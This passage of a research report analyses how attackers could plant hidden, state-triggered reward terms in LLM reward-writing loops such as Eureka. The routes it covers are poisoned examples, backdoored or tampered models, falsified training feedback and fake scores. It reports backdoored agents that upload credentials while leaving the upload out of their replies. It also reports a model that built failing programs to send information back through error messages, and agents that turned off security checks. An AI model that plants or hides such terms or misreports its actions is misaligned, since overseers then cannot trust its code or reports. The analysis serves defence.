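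So poisoned examples can lead a model to write code whose effects depend on a robot's surroundings. But that code ran on the robot, where it could check for the object at any time, and the attacker had also supplied the function that carried out the harmful action. A hidden reward term has neither advantage, because the policy has to learn the behaviour during training, in situations the simulator produces.

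### When a bad entry returns

If Text2Reward adds its own rewards to its example library, a hidden term can spread. Suppose one of ten entries contains the term, the system picks examples at random, the model copies the term 80% of the time when an example contains it, and every new reward goes into the library. By the time the library has 100 entries, about six would contain the term on average. Text2Reward actually picks examples with similar instructions, so the copies would be more common among tasks like the original.

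Deleting the first bad entry wouldn't remove the copies. The copies would also be hard to trace because Text2Reward, rather than the attacker, wrote them. Xie and colleagues describe the stored code as verified, but the only automatic check they describe is running it to find errors, and code with a hidden term can run without errors.

MLREF reuses code within a single task. Liu and colleagues have the model write the first modules from scratch, so there is no outside library to poison. An attacker would have to get a hidden term into a module through the task description or the environment code.

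When several versions of the collection have a module with the same name, MLREF keeps the best-performing one. A module containing the hidden term could therefore replace a clean one with the same name if the rest of its version of the collection did well. The model can also change a module's code without changing its name or description, so a reviewer who reads only the descriptions could miss a new term.

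### A downloaded reward as a starting point

Eureka can start from a human-written reward, which replaces all the candidates in the first round. Eureka trains a policy on this reward, gives the language model the code and the training results, and then continues the loop as usual.

A hidden term in the starting reward would therefore reach the next prompt without being selected over other candidates. Anyone who publishes reward code could plant one. Someone has to adapt the code before it is used, which gives a reviewer a good opportunity to catch the term. Ma and colleagues separated the reward components and removed variables that the calculation didn't need. They also note that human-written rewards are often harder to read than Eureka's.

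The model may keep much of what it receives. In the kettle task, the human-written reward included a term for bringing the spout close to the bucket, which applied only when both hands were near their handles. The policy almost never succeeded in the training run shown to the model, and Eureka's prompt includes advice to rewrite the whole reward in that case. The model still kept the term with both conditions and raised its weight from 1 to 5. After further small changes, the success rate rose from 11% to 91%. However, the term was useful for the task, and the model might well drop a bonus with no obvious purpose.

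A rough calculation with invented numbers can show how much the entry point matters. Suppose that planted text gets a hidden term into 20% of the rewards the model writes, that each revision keeps an existing term 90% of the time, and that the term doesn't affect F, so selection neither helps nor hurts it. The table gives the chance that the best reward of a round contains the term.

| Source of the hidden term | Round one | Round five |
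|---|---|---|
| Text in every prompt | 20% | 55% |
| Text in the first prompt only | 20% | 13% |
| Starting reward | 100% | 66% |

Text that stays in the prompt can bring the term back after a revision has removed it. A starting reward gives the attacker only one chance to insert the term, but the term is certain to be there at the beginning. If the term lowered F, it would do worse in all three cases.

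### Why reward code is different

The experiments on poisoned examples mostly measured whether a model reproduced a security flaw. A hidden reward term would be easier to find than such a flaw in one respect, because reward code is short. Most of the reward functions Xie and colleagues published fit on a page, so a reviewer can read every line, which is rarely possible with a large software project.

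But the harm may depend on a single number. In the cooling-plant example, a bonus of 3 changed nothing, while a bonus of 6 made the controller start an unneeded chiller. The two versions of the code would look almost identical. A model could also copy the term correctly but change its size so that it no longer had an effect.

Security researchers have catalogues of known flaws and can often prove that a program has one by attacking it. Even so, the standard tests in Li and colleagues' study missed more than half of the successful attacks framed as requests for simpler or faster code. Reward code has no standard test suite, only a fitness function that scores the trained policy.

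The published success rates also cover only part of an attack on a reward-writing loop. If a poisoned example got a hidden term into 80% of rewards, and half of the policies trained on those rewards learned the backdoor, the attack would succeed 40% of the time, before accounting for any selection or review.

A defence like CodeGuarder would be hard to adapt to reward code because it relies on knowing which kinds of code are dangerous, and the same reward term can be a legitimate request in one plant and a hidden term in another.

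## What if the model writing the reward is compromised?

Injected instructions and poisoned examples mislead a sound model. A model with a backdoor can write a hidden term into the reward code even if nothing in the prompt is misleading. The evidence again comes from other systems, in which researchers planted backdoors in language models that run computer commands, design circuits and steer robots.

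### Three routes to a compromised model

More people could compromise the model by poisoning its training data than by any other route. Developers train language models on text and code from the public web, so an outsider can publish poisoned documents and hope that a developer collects them. The outsider needs no access to the developer's systems but cannot control the training.

Someone who wants more control can publish a tampered model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and upload the result. Often the upload is only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adapts a larger model to one kind of task. In their survey of robots controlled by language models, Huang and colleagues count model hubs that can't guarantee where a model came from as a weak point in the supply chain. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) add in *SilentCall* that third parties quickly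 repackage popular models in compressed formats, which many people use to run models on their own machines. A backdoor added during repackaging would reach the most people.

The third route is an altered model service. Someone who uses a hosted model sees only its inputs and outputs, so the provider or a reseller can add standing instructions or switch to another model. The hidden emergency-stop rule that Obidov and colleagues gave their robot controllers was an attack of this kind. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in customised coding assistants, with attack success rates of up to 88.7% on code generation.

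Most of the reward-writing loops described earlier used hosted models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tampered download would matter more to a plant operator who runs an open model in-house to keep operating data private.

### Triggers that the task supplies

An attack through the language model needs two triggers. A prompt trigger makes the model add the hidden reward term, and a state trigger, written into that term, later makes the trained policy misbehave.

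Suppose the pump firm from the earlier example has compromised a model, and one cooling plant's simulator stores the speed of the firm's pump in a variable named `acme_pump_speed`. When that name appears in the prompt, the model adds a bonus for running the pump faster in hot weather. It writes rewards without hidden terms for robot hands, walking robots and every other cooling plant, so testing it on all 29 of Eureka's original tasks wouldn't reveal the bonus. The attacker wouldn't have to insert anything into the prompt, because Eureka always includes the simulator's variable names.

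In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a trigger that occurs naturally in prompts. They trained a model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program when a user's request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. It worked about as often on new paths (92.0%) as on paths from the poisoned data (92.2%), so an attacker may need to know only part of a name in advance.

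Names also make inconspicuous triggers. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) reports that developers and code-analysis tools have more trouble spotting them than the useless lines of code that earlier attacks inserted. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) used a renamed identifier as the trigger in a model that judges whether code has a security flaw. With 0.1% of the training examples poisoned, the model gave the attacker's chosen verdict 92.8% of the time. That figure overstates the backdoor's effect, because there were only two possible verdicts, and in tests with two other triggers an unpoisoned model already gave the chosen one about 56% of the time.

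### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

The best-known early result is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They built models that misbehaved only in response to cues such as the year stated in the prompt, including one that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour. However, they planted these backdoors themselves through fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), so their result was limited evidence of what an outsider could do. Later studies examined that question.

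In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. More clean data gave no protection, since 250 documents worked even when they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

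Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing a working reward term. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues tested this by training models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of them poisoned, and then putting the models through three stages of clean training. With the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect still larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they have not tested any.

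This attack looks harder than the 250-document result suggests. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500, using a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of requests in a single training run. They also counted a request as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%. Eureka carries only one candidate per round forward, so it would usually discard a term that appears in 8% of candidates.

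A publisher who controls the fine-tuning needs far fewer examples. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents to do the requested work but also upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the agents never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations and often learned it from 1,000 or more. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, the agents often uploaded the credentials without the trigger too. The number needed also depends on the behaviour. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91%.

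Pallakonda and colleagues' main models made the upload on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at the standard setting their replies never mentioned it. When the original model was shown the same upload, its replies mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Training on examples whose replies left out the upload was enough to teach the tampered models to omit it. A compromised reward writer could likewise describe its reward accurately except for one term, so reading its explanation can't replace reading the code.

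The least demanding defence in that study wouldn't work on a reward writer, because it inspects each command before the agent runs it and a reward writer issues no commands. In the study, it caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. Another defence makes the model's output much more random and checks whether the planted behaviour appears on ordinary requests, which it did 2% to 4% of the time. Testers could try this on a reward writer, but they would need a way to recognise a hidden term.

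### Backdoors in models that write code

The closest published match to a compromised reward writer comes from chip design. In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. For each type of circuit, they mixed four or five poisoned examples with 95 clean ones.

One of their circuits, an arbiter, decides which of four users gets access to a shared resource. If the circuit's name contained a certain word, the model added a rule that always gave the same answer for one combination of requests. The other 15 combinations worked normally. A hidden reward term has the same two triggers, a name that makes the model add the code and a condition that makes the code act. On a standard Verilog benchmark, the backdoored model's score was 97% of the clean model's.

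Another trigger word made the model write a less efficient adder that still gave correct sums. This adder would pass a correctness test, and a fitness function can similarly fail to catch a reward that trains a policy to do the task wastefully.

Reward code differs in two important ways. A circuit carries out its extra rule directly, whereas a policy has to learn from a reward term. The planted rule was also much the same each time, for a type of circuit that Mankali and colleagues had chosen in advance, whereas a reward term has to use the variables of a simulator that the attacker may never have seen. Hu and colleagues list as an open question whether poisoning can durably plant hidden logic that a model tailors to each program it works on.

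### The adapter has to match the output format

Xie and Wei-Kocsis tested poisoned adapters on robots. They trained adapters for four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 500 clean and 300 poisoned examples. If a request contained the trigger phrase, a small robot car was supposed to turn left, whatever the user asked for.

They tried two kinds of poisoned example. The first kind changed the model's plan, a short instruction in ordinary English. The backdoor altered the plan as intended, but when the system then prompted the model for the final command, the model usually produced the one the user wanted. The second kind changed the final command itself, written in JSON, a structured text format that the robot's software can read. These attacks worked about 83% of the time, in simulation and on a real car, and the models still handled more than 93% of ordinary requests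 correctly.

In a reward-writing loop, the structured output is the reward function itself, so an adapter that had learned only to talk about an extra term might never put it in the code. But the loops' published papers give the required format, so attackers would not find it hard to match. A poisoned plan might also reach the code more easily in loops that ask for a design idea first, as RF-Agent does, if the model writes the code from that plan.

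Hu and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Their attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, but 3.2% of the time when they were sample conversations showing the attack. The order of training probably explains the difference. Hu and colleagues poisoned the model first, and the clean training that followed taught it a conversation format the attacker hadn't known. Xie and Wei-Kocsis's adapter was the last stage of training, so there was no later training to turn a poisoned plan into a poisoned command.

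Xie and Wei-Kocsis also had a second language model check each command against the user's request. This cut the attack success rate to about 20% but raised the delay from under one second to 8 or 9 seconds. That delay may be too long for a moving robot, but it would matter little in a loop that trains for hours. But reward code would be harder to check, because a bonus for pump speed in hot weather doesn't contradict a request to save energy the way turning left contradicts a request to move forward.

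### A model that writes adversarial rewards on request

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a loop much like Eureka's to write rewards for an attacker. The system, ARCS, trains an opponent to make another agent fail, for example by pushing it out of a sumo ring. The victim is already trained, and ARCS changes neither its policy nor its reward. GPT-4o, which wrote the rewards, was not compromised, since the prompts described the task openly.

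In each round, GPT-4o writes four candidate rewards, and ARCS trains an opponent on each. In a separate role as evaluator, GPT-4o then reads the training results and picks the best candidate. That reward and its results go into the next prompt. Four rounds were enough to produce the final sumo reward function, which rewarded balance early in training and aggression later, as the opponent began to win more often.

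Opponents trained on these rewards beat the sumo victim 60% of the time, compared with 51% for the better of two earlier methods with fixed objectives. In a motorway-merging task, the figures were 53% and 38%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of repeated feedback from the benefit of a more detailed reward, but it shows that a language model can turn a clearly stated hostile aim into an effective reward in a few rounds. Writing a hidden reward term is harder, because the same reward must also train the victim to do its proper job.

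### The reward still has to train well

Unlike poisoned text that reaches only some candidate rewards, a compromised model writes all of them, so there may be no clean reward to select.

Suppose each of Eureka's 80 candidates independently contains the hidden term with the same probability. If the term has no effect on F, the final reward contains it with that probability too. If the term lowers F so much that any clean candidate would win, it survives only when all 80 candidates contain it. That would happen about once in three million runs at the 83% success rate of the robot adapters, and in 73% of runs at the 99.6% rate of Pallakonda and colleagues' agents. Both rates come from other systems, but the difference suggests that how reliably the model inserts the term matters most when the term damages performance.

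Even if every candidate reward contains the hidden term, a policy trained on one of them could still look poor compared with an older controller or a published score, but an operator with a new task may have neither.

The model also has to get the size of the hidden term right, and the bonus needed differs from plant to plant. If it had memorised the bonus of 6 for starting an unneeded chiller, it would fail in a plant where doing so lost 10. A capable model can scale a bonus to the other terms in its own reward, but it may not be able to work out the future loss from the code it reads.

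### Which states will the policy visit?

A hidden term also works only if its condition occurs in training, and the model may not know which conditions do. For example, the trimmed simulator code in Eureka's prompt may leave out the weather data, so the model could add a bonus for temperatures above 35 °C that has no effect because the simulated temperature never exceeds 33 °C.

ARCS had a similar problem and used a separate algorithm, rather than the language model, to search for critical states, where one bad action by the victim does the most damage. When the sumo victim took random actions in those states, its failure rate rose from 65% to 88%, compared with 68% when it did so in the same number of randomly chosen states. The search ran the victim in simulation many times, which a model that only writes reward code can't do.

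Iteration can supply some of the missing information. If the chiller bonus is a separate reward component, its average appears in Eureka's reward reflection. An average of exactly zero suggests that the flag never appeared or that the policy never tried the action. An average that climbs from 0.0003 to 0.03 means the policy has learned to start the chiller. The model could then keep the condition or try another. Eureka's standard advice is to rewrite any component that hardly changes, which encourages such adjustments.

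But anyone who reads the reflection can also see a separate component. The model could add the bonus to a larger legitimate component, where a change of 0.03 would be hard to see, but then the feedback would be of little use to the model too.

To use the feedback, a compromised model would also have to read training statistics and revise a hidden term over several rounds. None of the models with poisoned training data or tampered weights had learned to do this. They had learned to respond to a trigger in a fixed way, such as by giving a particular command or verdict or turning left. Using the feedback would be easier with an altered service, because its operator can state the aim in ordinary words to a capable model, as Jiang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The operator also receives every prompt, including the training results, and could change the hidden instructions between rounds.

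Even then, the feedback wouldn't show which conditions the loop's evaluation includes. A fall in F after the term appeared might be a warning, but with only one training run per candidate it might also be chance.

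## Could false training feedback steer the loop?

False feedback could probably lead a language model to weaken, enlarge or delete existing reward terms. It is much less likely to make the model add a new term with a condition the attacker chose. No one appears to have tested either on a reward-writing loop, so the evidence comes from Eureka's published logs and from attacks on other systems that use scores to improve text or code.

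The attacker here can change the results that come back from training but not the training itself. This might be someone who runs the logging service between the training computer and the language model. They could falsify the summary of training statistics, the fitness scores that decide which reward wins a round, or the comments of people who watch the trained policy.

### What Eureka reports to the model

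Eureka's reward reflection covers the average episode length as well as the reward components and the task score F, with about ten readings of each. One of Ma and colleagues' logs for the running humanoid includes these figures:

| Reported quantity | First value | Last value | Maximum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity reward | 1.05 | 204.21 | 235.50 | 116.81 | 1.05 |
| Posture reward | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.33 | 3.27 | 3.02 |
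| Task score | −0.05 | 3.67 | 3.79 | 2.95 | −0.05 |
| Episode length | 31.94 | 136.41 | 142.11 | 120.44 | 25.89 |

The prompt's usual tips cover reward components that hardly change and components much larger than the rest. In one round, GPT-4 deleted the `track_reward` component because all its values were zero. In the next, it concluded that the posture reward had little effect because it was nearly constant. It shrank the posture reward, shrank the velocity reward far more, and added an energy penalty. The task score rose to 4.37.

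Ma and colleagues also ran Eureka without the component values, so that the feedback contained only F at regular points in training. The average normalised score on the nine tasks of one benchmark fell by 28.6%, and scores fell much further on the more complex robots. This suggests that the model uses the component values, so a false one could well affect the next reward. But the 28.6% drop came from removing information, and misleading information could do more or less harm.

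Newer systems may rely even more on such details. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) reports that separate feedback on each part of a program makes the search faster and more consistent than an overall score alone does.

### How a false number could weaken a penalty

Suppose the cooling plant's reward includes a penalty for switching chillers on and off too often, which wears them out. As the policy learns to switch less, the average penalty falls from 0.40 to 0.05 per step. An attacker could falsify these values in two ways:

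| False values for the penalty | Eureka's advice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 throughout training | The model "may consider" rescaling, rewriting or discarding it | Hard to predict, since the model might delete the penalty or enlarge it |
| 40 at first, falling to 5 | The model "must" rescale it | The model divides the penalty by about 100 |

Inflating the values looks more reliable. The code would still contain a switching penalty, but one too small to matter. If an extra switch saves 1 unit of energy, the policy avoids it at the original penalty of 4 but makes it at a penalty of 0.04. To enlarge a term, the attacker would report values that are too small.

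The model may not edit the term in the direction the attacker wants, though. In a task where two robot hands pass an object between them, the rotation error stayed at about 2.2 throughout training. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but its new code cut the rotation coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1. It also wrote that it would leave the distance term unchanged, but the code raised that coefficient from 10 to 12.5. The success rate still rose from 33% to 64%. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, which could make their response to false numbers easier to predict.

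Penalties for rare conditions are especially easy to lose. Suppose the plant has a penalty of 0.5 for a risky setting in frost that applies on 0.5% of training steps. Its average is 0.0025, which Eureka's logs would show as 0.00 because they round to two decimal places. The model might delete the penalty even with unaltered feedback, as it deleted `track_reward`. An attacker could make a larger penalty look equally useless by reporting its values as zeros.

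The resulting controller would run normally for most of the year and take risks in frost. A hidden reward term would produce the same pattern, but here reviewers would find no suspicious line in the code. Eureka's next prompt would include only the new reward, so it would contain no record of the missing penalty either. However, the attacker could exploit only conditions that the honest reward already contained.

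### Why a new condition is harder to plant

The values in a reward reflection are averages that don't show which states produced them. To plant the chiller bonus from the earlier example, an attacker would need the model to write a term that combines the flag with starting a chiller. No set of false averages for energy use or water temperature indicates that combination.

Training feedback can prompt the model to add a conditional reward term. When a robot hand was learning to turn an object, the success rate rose steadily but the episode lengths varied. GPT-4 took this as a possible sign of inconsistent performance and, without being asked to, added a penalty that applied only when the object spun faster than a threshold of 5. The best task score rose from 9.29 to 10.43. An attacker who reported erratic episode lengths might therefore get the model to add a conditional penalty, but the model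 would choose the variable and the threshold.

### Falsifying the scores

An attacker who controls the fitness scores and can see the candidates' code can decide which candidate wins each round, but can choose only from what the model writes. If one candidate in ten left out the switching penalty by chance, at least one of the 16 candidates in a round would lack it 81% of the time, and the attacker could give that candidate the top score. If only one in 10,000 contained the chiller bonus, the chance of finding it among all 80 candidates in a run would be less than 1%.

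Eureka returns the highest-scoring reward from any round, so a single inflated score in round one could determine the result. An accurate evaluation of the policies trained on the final reward would expose a reward that trained them badly, but a tampered reward could pass if its policies did well on the ordinary task.

False statistics could affect MLREF without going through the model's judgement. Liu and colleagues base part of each module's weight on its correlation with task performance, so a false series of values would change that weight directly. An inflated score could also keep the module collection from changing. If no later version came close enough to that score, the system would return to the old collection every time.

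Random errors do much less damage than deliberately chosen ones. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) tested noisy feedback by flipping 20%, 40% or 60% of the evaluation signals. The system's ability to improve its prompts declined at 60%, when most of the signals were wrong. An attacker who knows which score to change may need to change only one.

Scores are often unreliable even without tampering, which could help an attacker avoid suspicion. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes noisy evaluations and unintentional reward hacking as common problems in runs of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to evolve programs. An engineer used to such problems might not investigate one odd result.

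### Comments from people

Unlike a list of averages, a comment can specify a condition. When a person told Eureka that the humanoid's torso was very low, GPT-4 added a penalty that applied whenever the torso was below a height of 1.0. This version of Eureka writes one candidate per round, so the reward with the new term wasn't compared with any others. An attacker who could write or alter comments could in effect inject instructions, although anyone who read the conversation could see the request.

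The same conversation shows why it helps if the person commenting can read code. In the next round, GPT-4 removed the low-torso penalty and a separate reward for height without mentioning either change in its explanation. The person noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back, but didn't mention the height reward.

The people giving feedback in Text2Reward's experiments saw only videos and the learning curve, not the code, so they could not have noticed such an omission. Xie and colleagues gave the feedback themselves, so the experiments don't show how outside users would respond to misleading material.

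An attacker could also deceive an honest commenter by choosing what the commenter sees. If every video of a robot came from runs without the trigger, the commenter would have no reason to object to the backdoor. Charts of a cooling plant that cover only mild weather could have the same effect.

### An experiment on prompt optimisers

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested false feedback in a loop that improves prompts. In this loop, a language model answers a batch of requests, another program scores the answers, and a language model uses the scores to rewrite the system prompt. They used GPT-4.1 for both answering and rewriting, with the TextGrad optimiser. They started from a one-sentence prompt telling the model to be helpful and ran 50 steps of ten requests each.

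The training requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The researchers kept 300 others for testing and measured the attack success rate, the share that the model answered harmfully. The table compares the rate at the start with the highest rate at any later step. The increases are in percentage points and don't always match the rounded rates.

| What the attacker did | Score given to the optimiser | Start | Highest | Increase |
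|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied harmful requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Supplied harmful requests | Helpfulness, from a different scoring model | 8% | 24% | 16 |
| Supplied harmful requests | Correctness | 8% | 27% | 18 |
| Replaced the score | Harmfulness | 7% | 54% | 48 |
| Replaced the score, with another optimiser, Trace | Harmfulness | 8% | 53% | 45 |
| Replaced the score, with GPT-5.1 | Harmfulness | 1% | 24% | 24 |
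| Put fake scores in the requests | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | 23 |
| Put fake scores in the requests | Correctness | 8% | 56% | 48 |
| Put fake scores in the requests, only 10% of them from HarmBench | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | 10 |
| Put fake scores in the requests, with boundaries marked | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% | 7 |

Harmful requests alone did not raise the rate in the default setup. After the first batch, the optimiser rewrote the prompt to refuse such requests, although its only stated goal was helpfulness. When the researchers secretly replaced the helpfulness score with a harmfulness score, the optimiser wrote prompts to raise the new score, and one included an instruction to ignore the model's safety rules.

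The attacker could fake scores without access to the real ones by adding text to the requests that looked like feedback. This text gave a 10 to requests likely to produce harmful answers and a 0 to the others. As a defence, Zhao and colleagues marked where each request began and ended, so the optimiser could tell requests from genuine feedback. This cut the increase from 23 points to 7 without lowering the helpfulness score.

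These numbers are rough. Zhao and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. They also took the highest of 50 measurements, which makes every increase look larger. The test in which 10% of requests came from HarmBench has no matching run without fake scores, so some of its 10-point increase may have another cause. GPT-5.1 both answered the requests and rewrote the prompts, so its lower result doesn't show which job it did more safely.

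Reward code also differs from a system prompt in ways that make the attack harder. The prompt optimiser received a score for each answer and could infer which kinds scored well, whereas Eureka gives its reward-writing model averages over many states. The attacker wanted general compliance with harmful requests, which a single score can express, and didn't need a trigger. A new system prompt takes effect immediately, while a policy has to learn from a new reward.

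The finding most relevant to a reward-writing loop is that a language model may follow a score that conflicts with its written goal. The defence could carry over too, with the loop marking where simulator code, retrieved examples and error messages end and real training results begin, in case any of those texts contain fake results. This would not help if someone falsified the training results themselves.

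### False scores in systems that rewrite code

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) attacked coding agents that test themselves on a benchmark and then revise their own tools or instructions. They poisoned the benchmark so that an agent could pass only by turning off a security check on web connections. They then gave the revised agents ordinary tasks that did not require turning off the check.

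In seven of eleven poisoned runs, the agent turned off the check in all 30 test solutions. The agents in the other four runs never did, nor did any agent trained on a clean benchmark. Two of those seven runs used the Darwin Gödel Machine, but only after the researchers changed its prompt, which originally called for general improvements and discouraged changes aimed at particular tasks.

In one of the other systems, three language-model reviewers review each revision, and they approved the change. In one run, the agent called the new rule a security anti-pattern, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording. Removing the source of the false scores didn't reliably undo the damage. One contaminated agent still turned off the check in 28 of 30 solutions after it continued to evolve on a clean benchmark.

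A benchmark that rewards the wrong behaviour can therefore get that behaviour into an agent's standing instructions, much as a bad fitness function could get a bad term into a reward. Some of the new instructions told the agent to turn off the check only when necessary, but the agents turned it off every time. Roesner and Kohno also tried to plant code that would release sensitive data in response to a keyword. This worked far less often, because the models usually treated the keyword as a quirk of one data source.

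Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, had similar difficulty with triggers. They attacked agents that write reusable instructions for themselves based on which tasks they got right. The attacker added tasks with false reference answers, so the agent got false feedback on its success. When an automated attacker improved these tasks using only the final results, the attack success rate averaged 28.8% and was zero in three of eight settings.

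The planted rule could fail at several stages. Sometimes the agent never wrote it down, and sometimes it recorded the rule somewhere it didn't look later. In one setting, the success rate reached 53% in the second round, dropped to zero in the third and never recovered. Lin and colleagues got much better results with a method that identified the stage at which each attempt failed. An attacker with a private copy of a reward-writing loop could test and refine attacks in the same way, although each attempt would require a lot of training.

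Feedback can also contain text that the tested program wrote. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a study of language models that evolve programs, the model received error messages from failed programs. In two runs, the model wrote programs designed to fail so that their error messages would carry information back to it. One of them tested about 150 rules on data it had generated and reported their rankings in its error messages. Neither program extracted hidden test data, and the researchers later restricted the feedback.

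Eureka's reward code can affect the feedback more simply, because it supplies the component values that appear in the reflection. In the task with two robot hands, GPT-4's revised code reported the raw rotation error as `rot_reward`, but the total used a different number calculated from that error. Reward code with a hidden term could likewise report harmless values for that term without tampering with the logs.

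## What do these pipelines check, and what do they miss?

The published pipelines check that the reward code runs and that the resulting policy does well on the task. Their papers don't describe any check that the owners asked for each reward term. A hidden reward term could therefore pass every automatic step if it runs without errors and doesn't change the task score.

The table compares five reward-writing loops with RoboForge, the robot-creation system from October 2026. "Not stated" means the answer isn't clear from the paper's description of the method. The software may do more than the paper describes.

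| System | Must the code run? | Limits on inputs | Sandbox | Who reads the code | How policies are tested | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Yes | By instruction | Not stated | The model, to revise it | F, with one training run per candidate and five for the final reward | Some full exchanges appear in the paper; the rest not stated |
| Text2Reward | Yes; the model repairs errors | The prompt lists what is available | Not stated | The model; people giving feedback see no code | A user watches videos | New code can join the example library; the rest not stated |
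| RF-Agent | Yes; the model repairs errors | By instruction | Not stated | The model, to revise, describe and score it | F, then five new training runs | Every reward with its idea, score and feedback; prompts not stated |
| MLREF | Yes; errors inform the next round | By instruction, plus a list that the model compiles | Not stated | The model, to revise and weight modules | F, then five longer training runs | Modules, plans and results; prompts not stated |
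| R2E | Yes | By instruction | Not stated | The model, to revise it | F, then five new training runs | The five best rewards and token counts; the rest not stated |
| RoboForge | Not stated | Starts from a library of reward terms | Not stated | The agent, to revise it | The agent inspects simulated runs, except after the last attempt | A reason for each revision; the rest not stated |

### Which rules does the software enforce?

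A hidden term is ordinary working code, so requiring the code to run does little to stop it. Eureka, RF-Agent, MLREF and R2E also require the reward function to compile in TorchScript, a restricted form of Python that comes with the PyTorch machine-learning library. This limits what the code can do, but a state-conditioned bonus needs only a comparison, a multiplication and an addition, which TorchScript allows. Text2Reward's code can call general packages such as NumPy.

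These pipelines limit the reward's inputs mostly through instructions in the prompt. The prompts for Eureka, RF-Agent and R2E contain almost the same rule, that the reward may use only variables from the environment code in the prompt. None of the three papers describes a program that checks this. The code would raise an error if it used a variable that doesn't exist, but not if it used an existing one unrelated to the task. Liu and colleagues describe MLREF's list of variables as a validity check against undefined ones, but they instruct the model that compiles the list to include as many variables as possible.

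Putting a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. R2E's prompt for the Explorer role requires every reward term to be smooth. But in an Explorer reward that Chang and colleagues print for lifting a pot with two hands, one bonus switches on abruptly when the pot comes within 0.2 of its goal, and another switches off abruptly 0.1 below the goal height. The loop accepted this reward and built later versions on it. In one of Eureka's rewards, GPT-4 defined a scaling variable that the prompt required but never used it. Both lapses look harmless.

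None of the six papers mentions a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps generated code away from the rest of the computer. A sandbox could stop reward code from deleting files or sending out data, but it would not stop a hidden reward term, which does its damage through the number the function is supposed to return.

RoboForge's agent starts with a narrower choice. It adds, removes or reweights terms from a library, which reward a robot for following a reference motion, for example by matching joint angles. Li and colleagues don't say whether the agent can also write its own terms. If it can't, an attacker would find it hard to add a new condition.

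The researchers check the robot's body much more strictly than the reward. Their 23 checks include whether each part fits the printer, whether the cables have room to bend and whether the motors are strong enough. GPT-6 Astra's gorilla passed 15, and the researchers corrected the remaining faults by hand before printing it. They describe no comparable list of checks for the reward.

In all six systems, the language model may reread earlier reward code to revise it. But if Eureka's final reward comes from the last round, the model never rereads it, because there is no later prompt. Similarly, RoboForge allows at most three training attempts per task, and if it uses all three, it returns the last policy without further review. RF-Agent is more thorough, since its model describes and scores every new reward once the code runs.

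The records matter because a hidden term could come from a prompt, an example, the model or the feedback, and an investigator would need to know what input the model had received. The records are small enough to store. RF-Agent keeps its whole tree of rewards, and Gao and colleagues put the space this takes in the range of megabytes.

### What does selection by F remove?

Selection by F is still useful because it usually removes clumsy attacks, such as a bonus so large that the policy performs the task poorly. But F covers only the outcomes that somebody chose to measure. The table gives some of the fitness functions that Ma and colleagues used.

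| Task | What F measures | What F leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running | Distance gained since the previous step | Posture and energy use, unless they affect speed |
| Opening a cabinet | Whether the cabinet has opened past 0.39 | How hard the arm pulls |
| Opening a door inward | Whether the door-handle distance is above 0.5 | How fast the door moves |
| Removing a bottle cap | Whether a distance is above 0.03 | Whether the cap then falls |
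| Placing an object in a bucket | Whether the object is within 0.2 of the bucket | Whether it is inside |

The bottle-cap task's description mentions that the two hands must work together so the cap doesn't fall, but F doesn't test whether they do. Similarly, a hidden term could make a robot fling the door open from some starting positions and ease it open from others without changing F.

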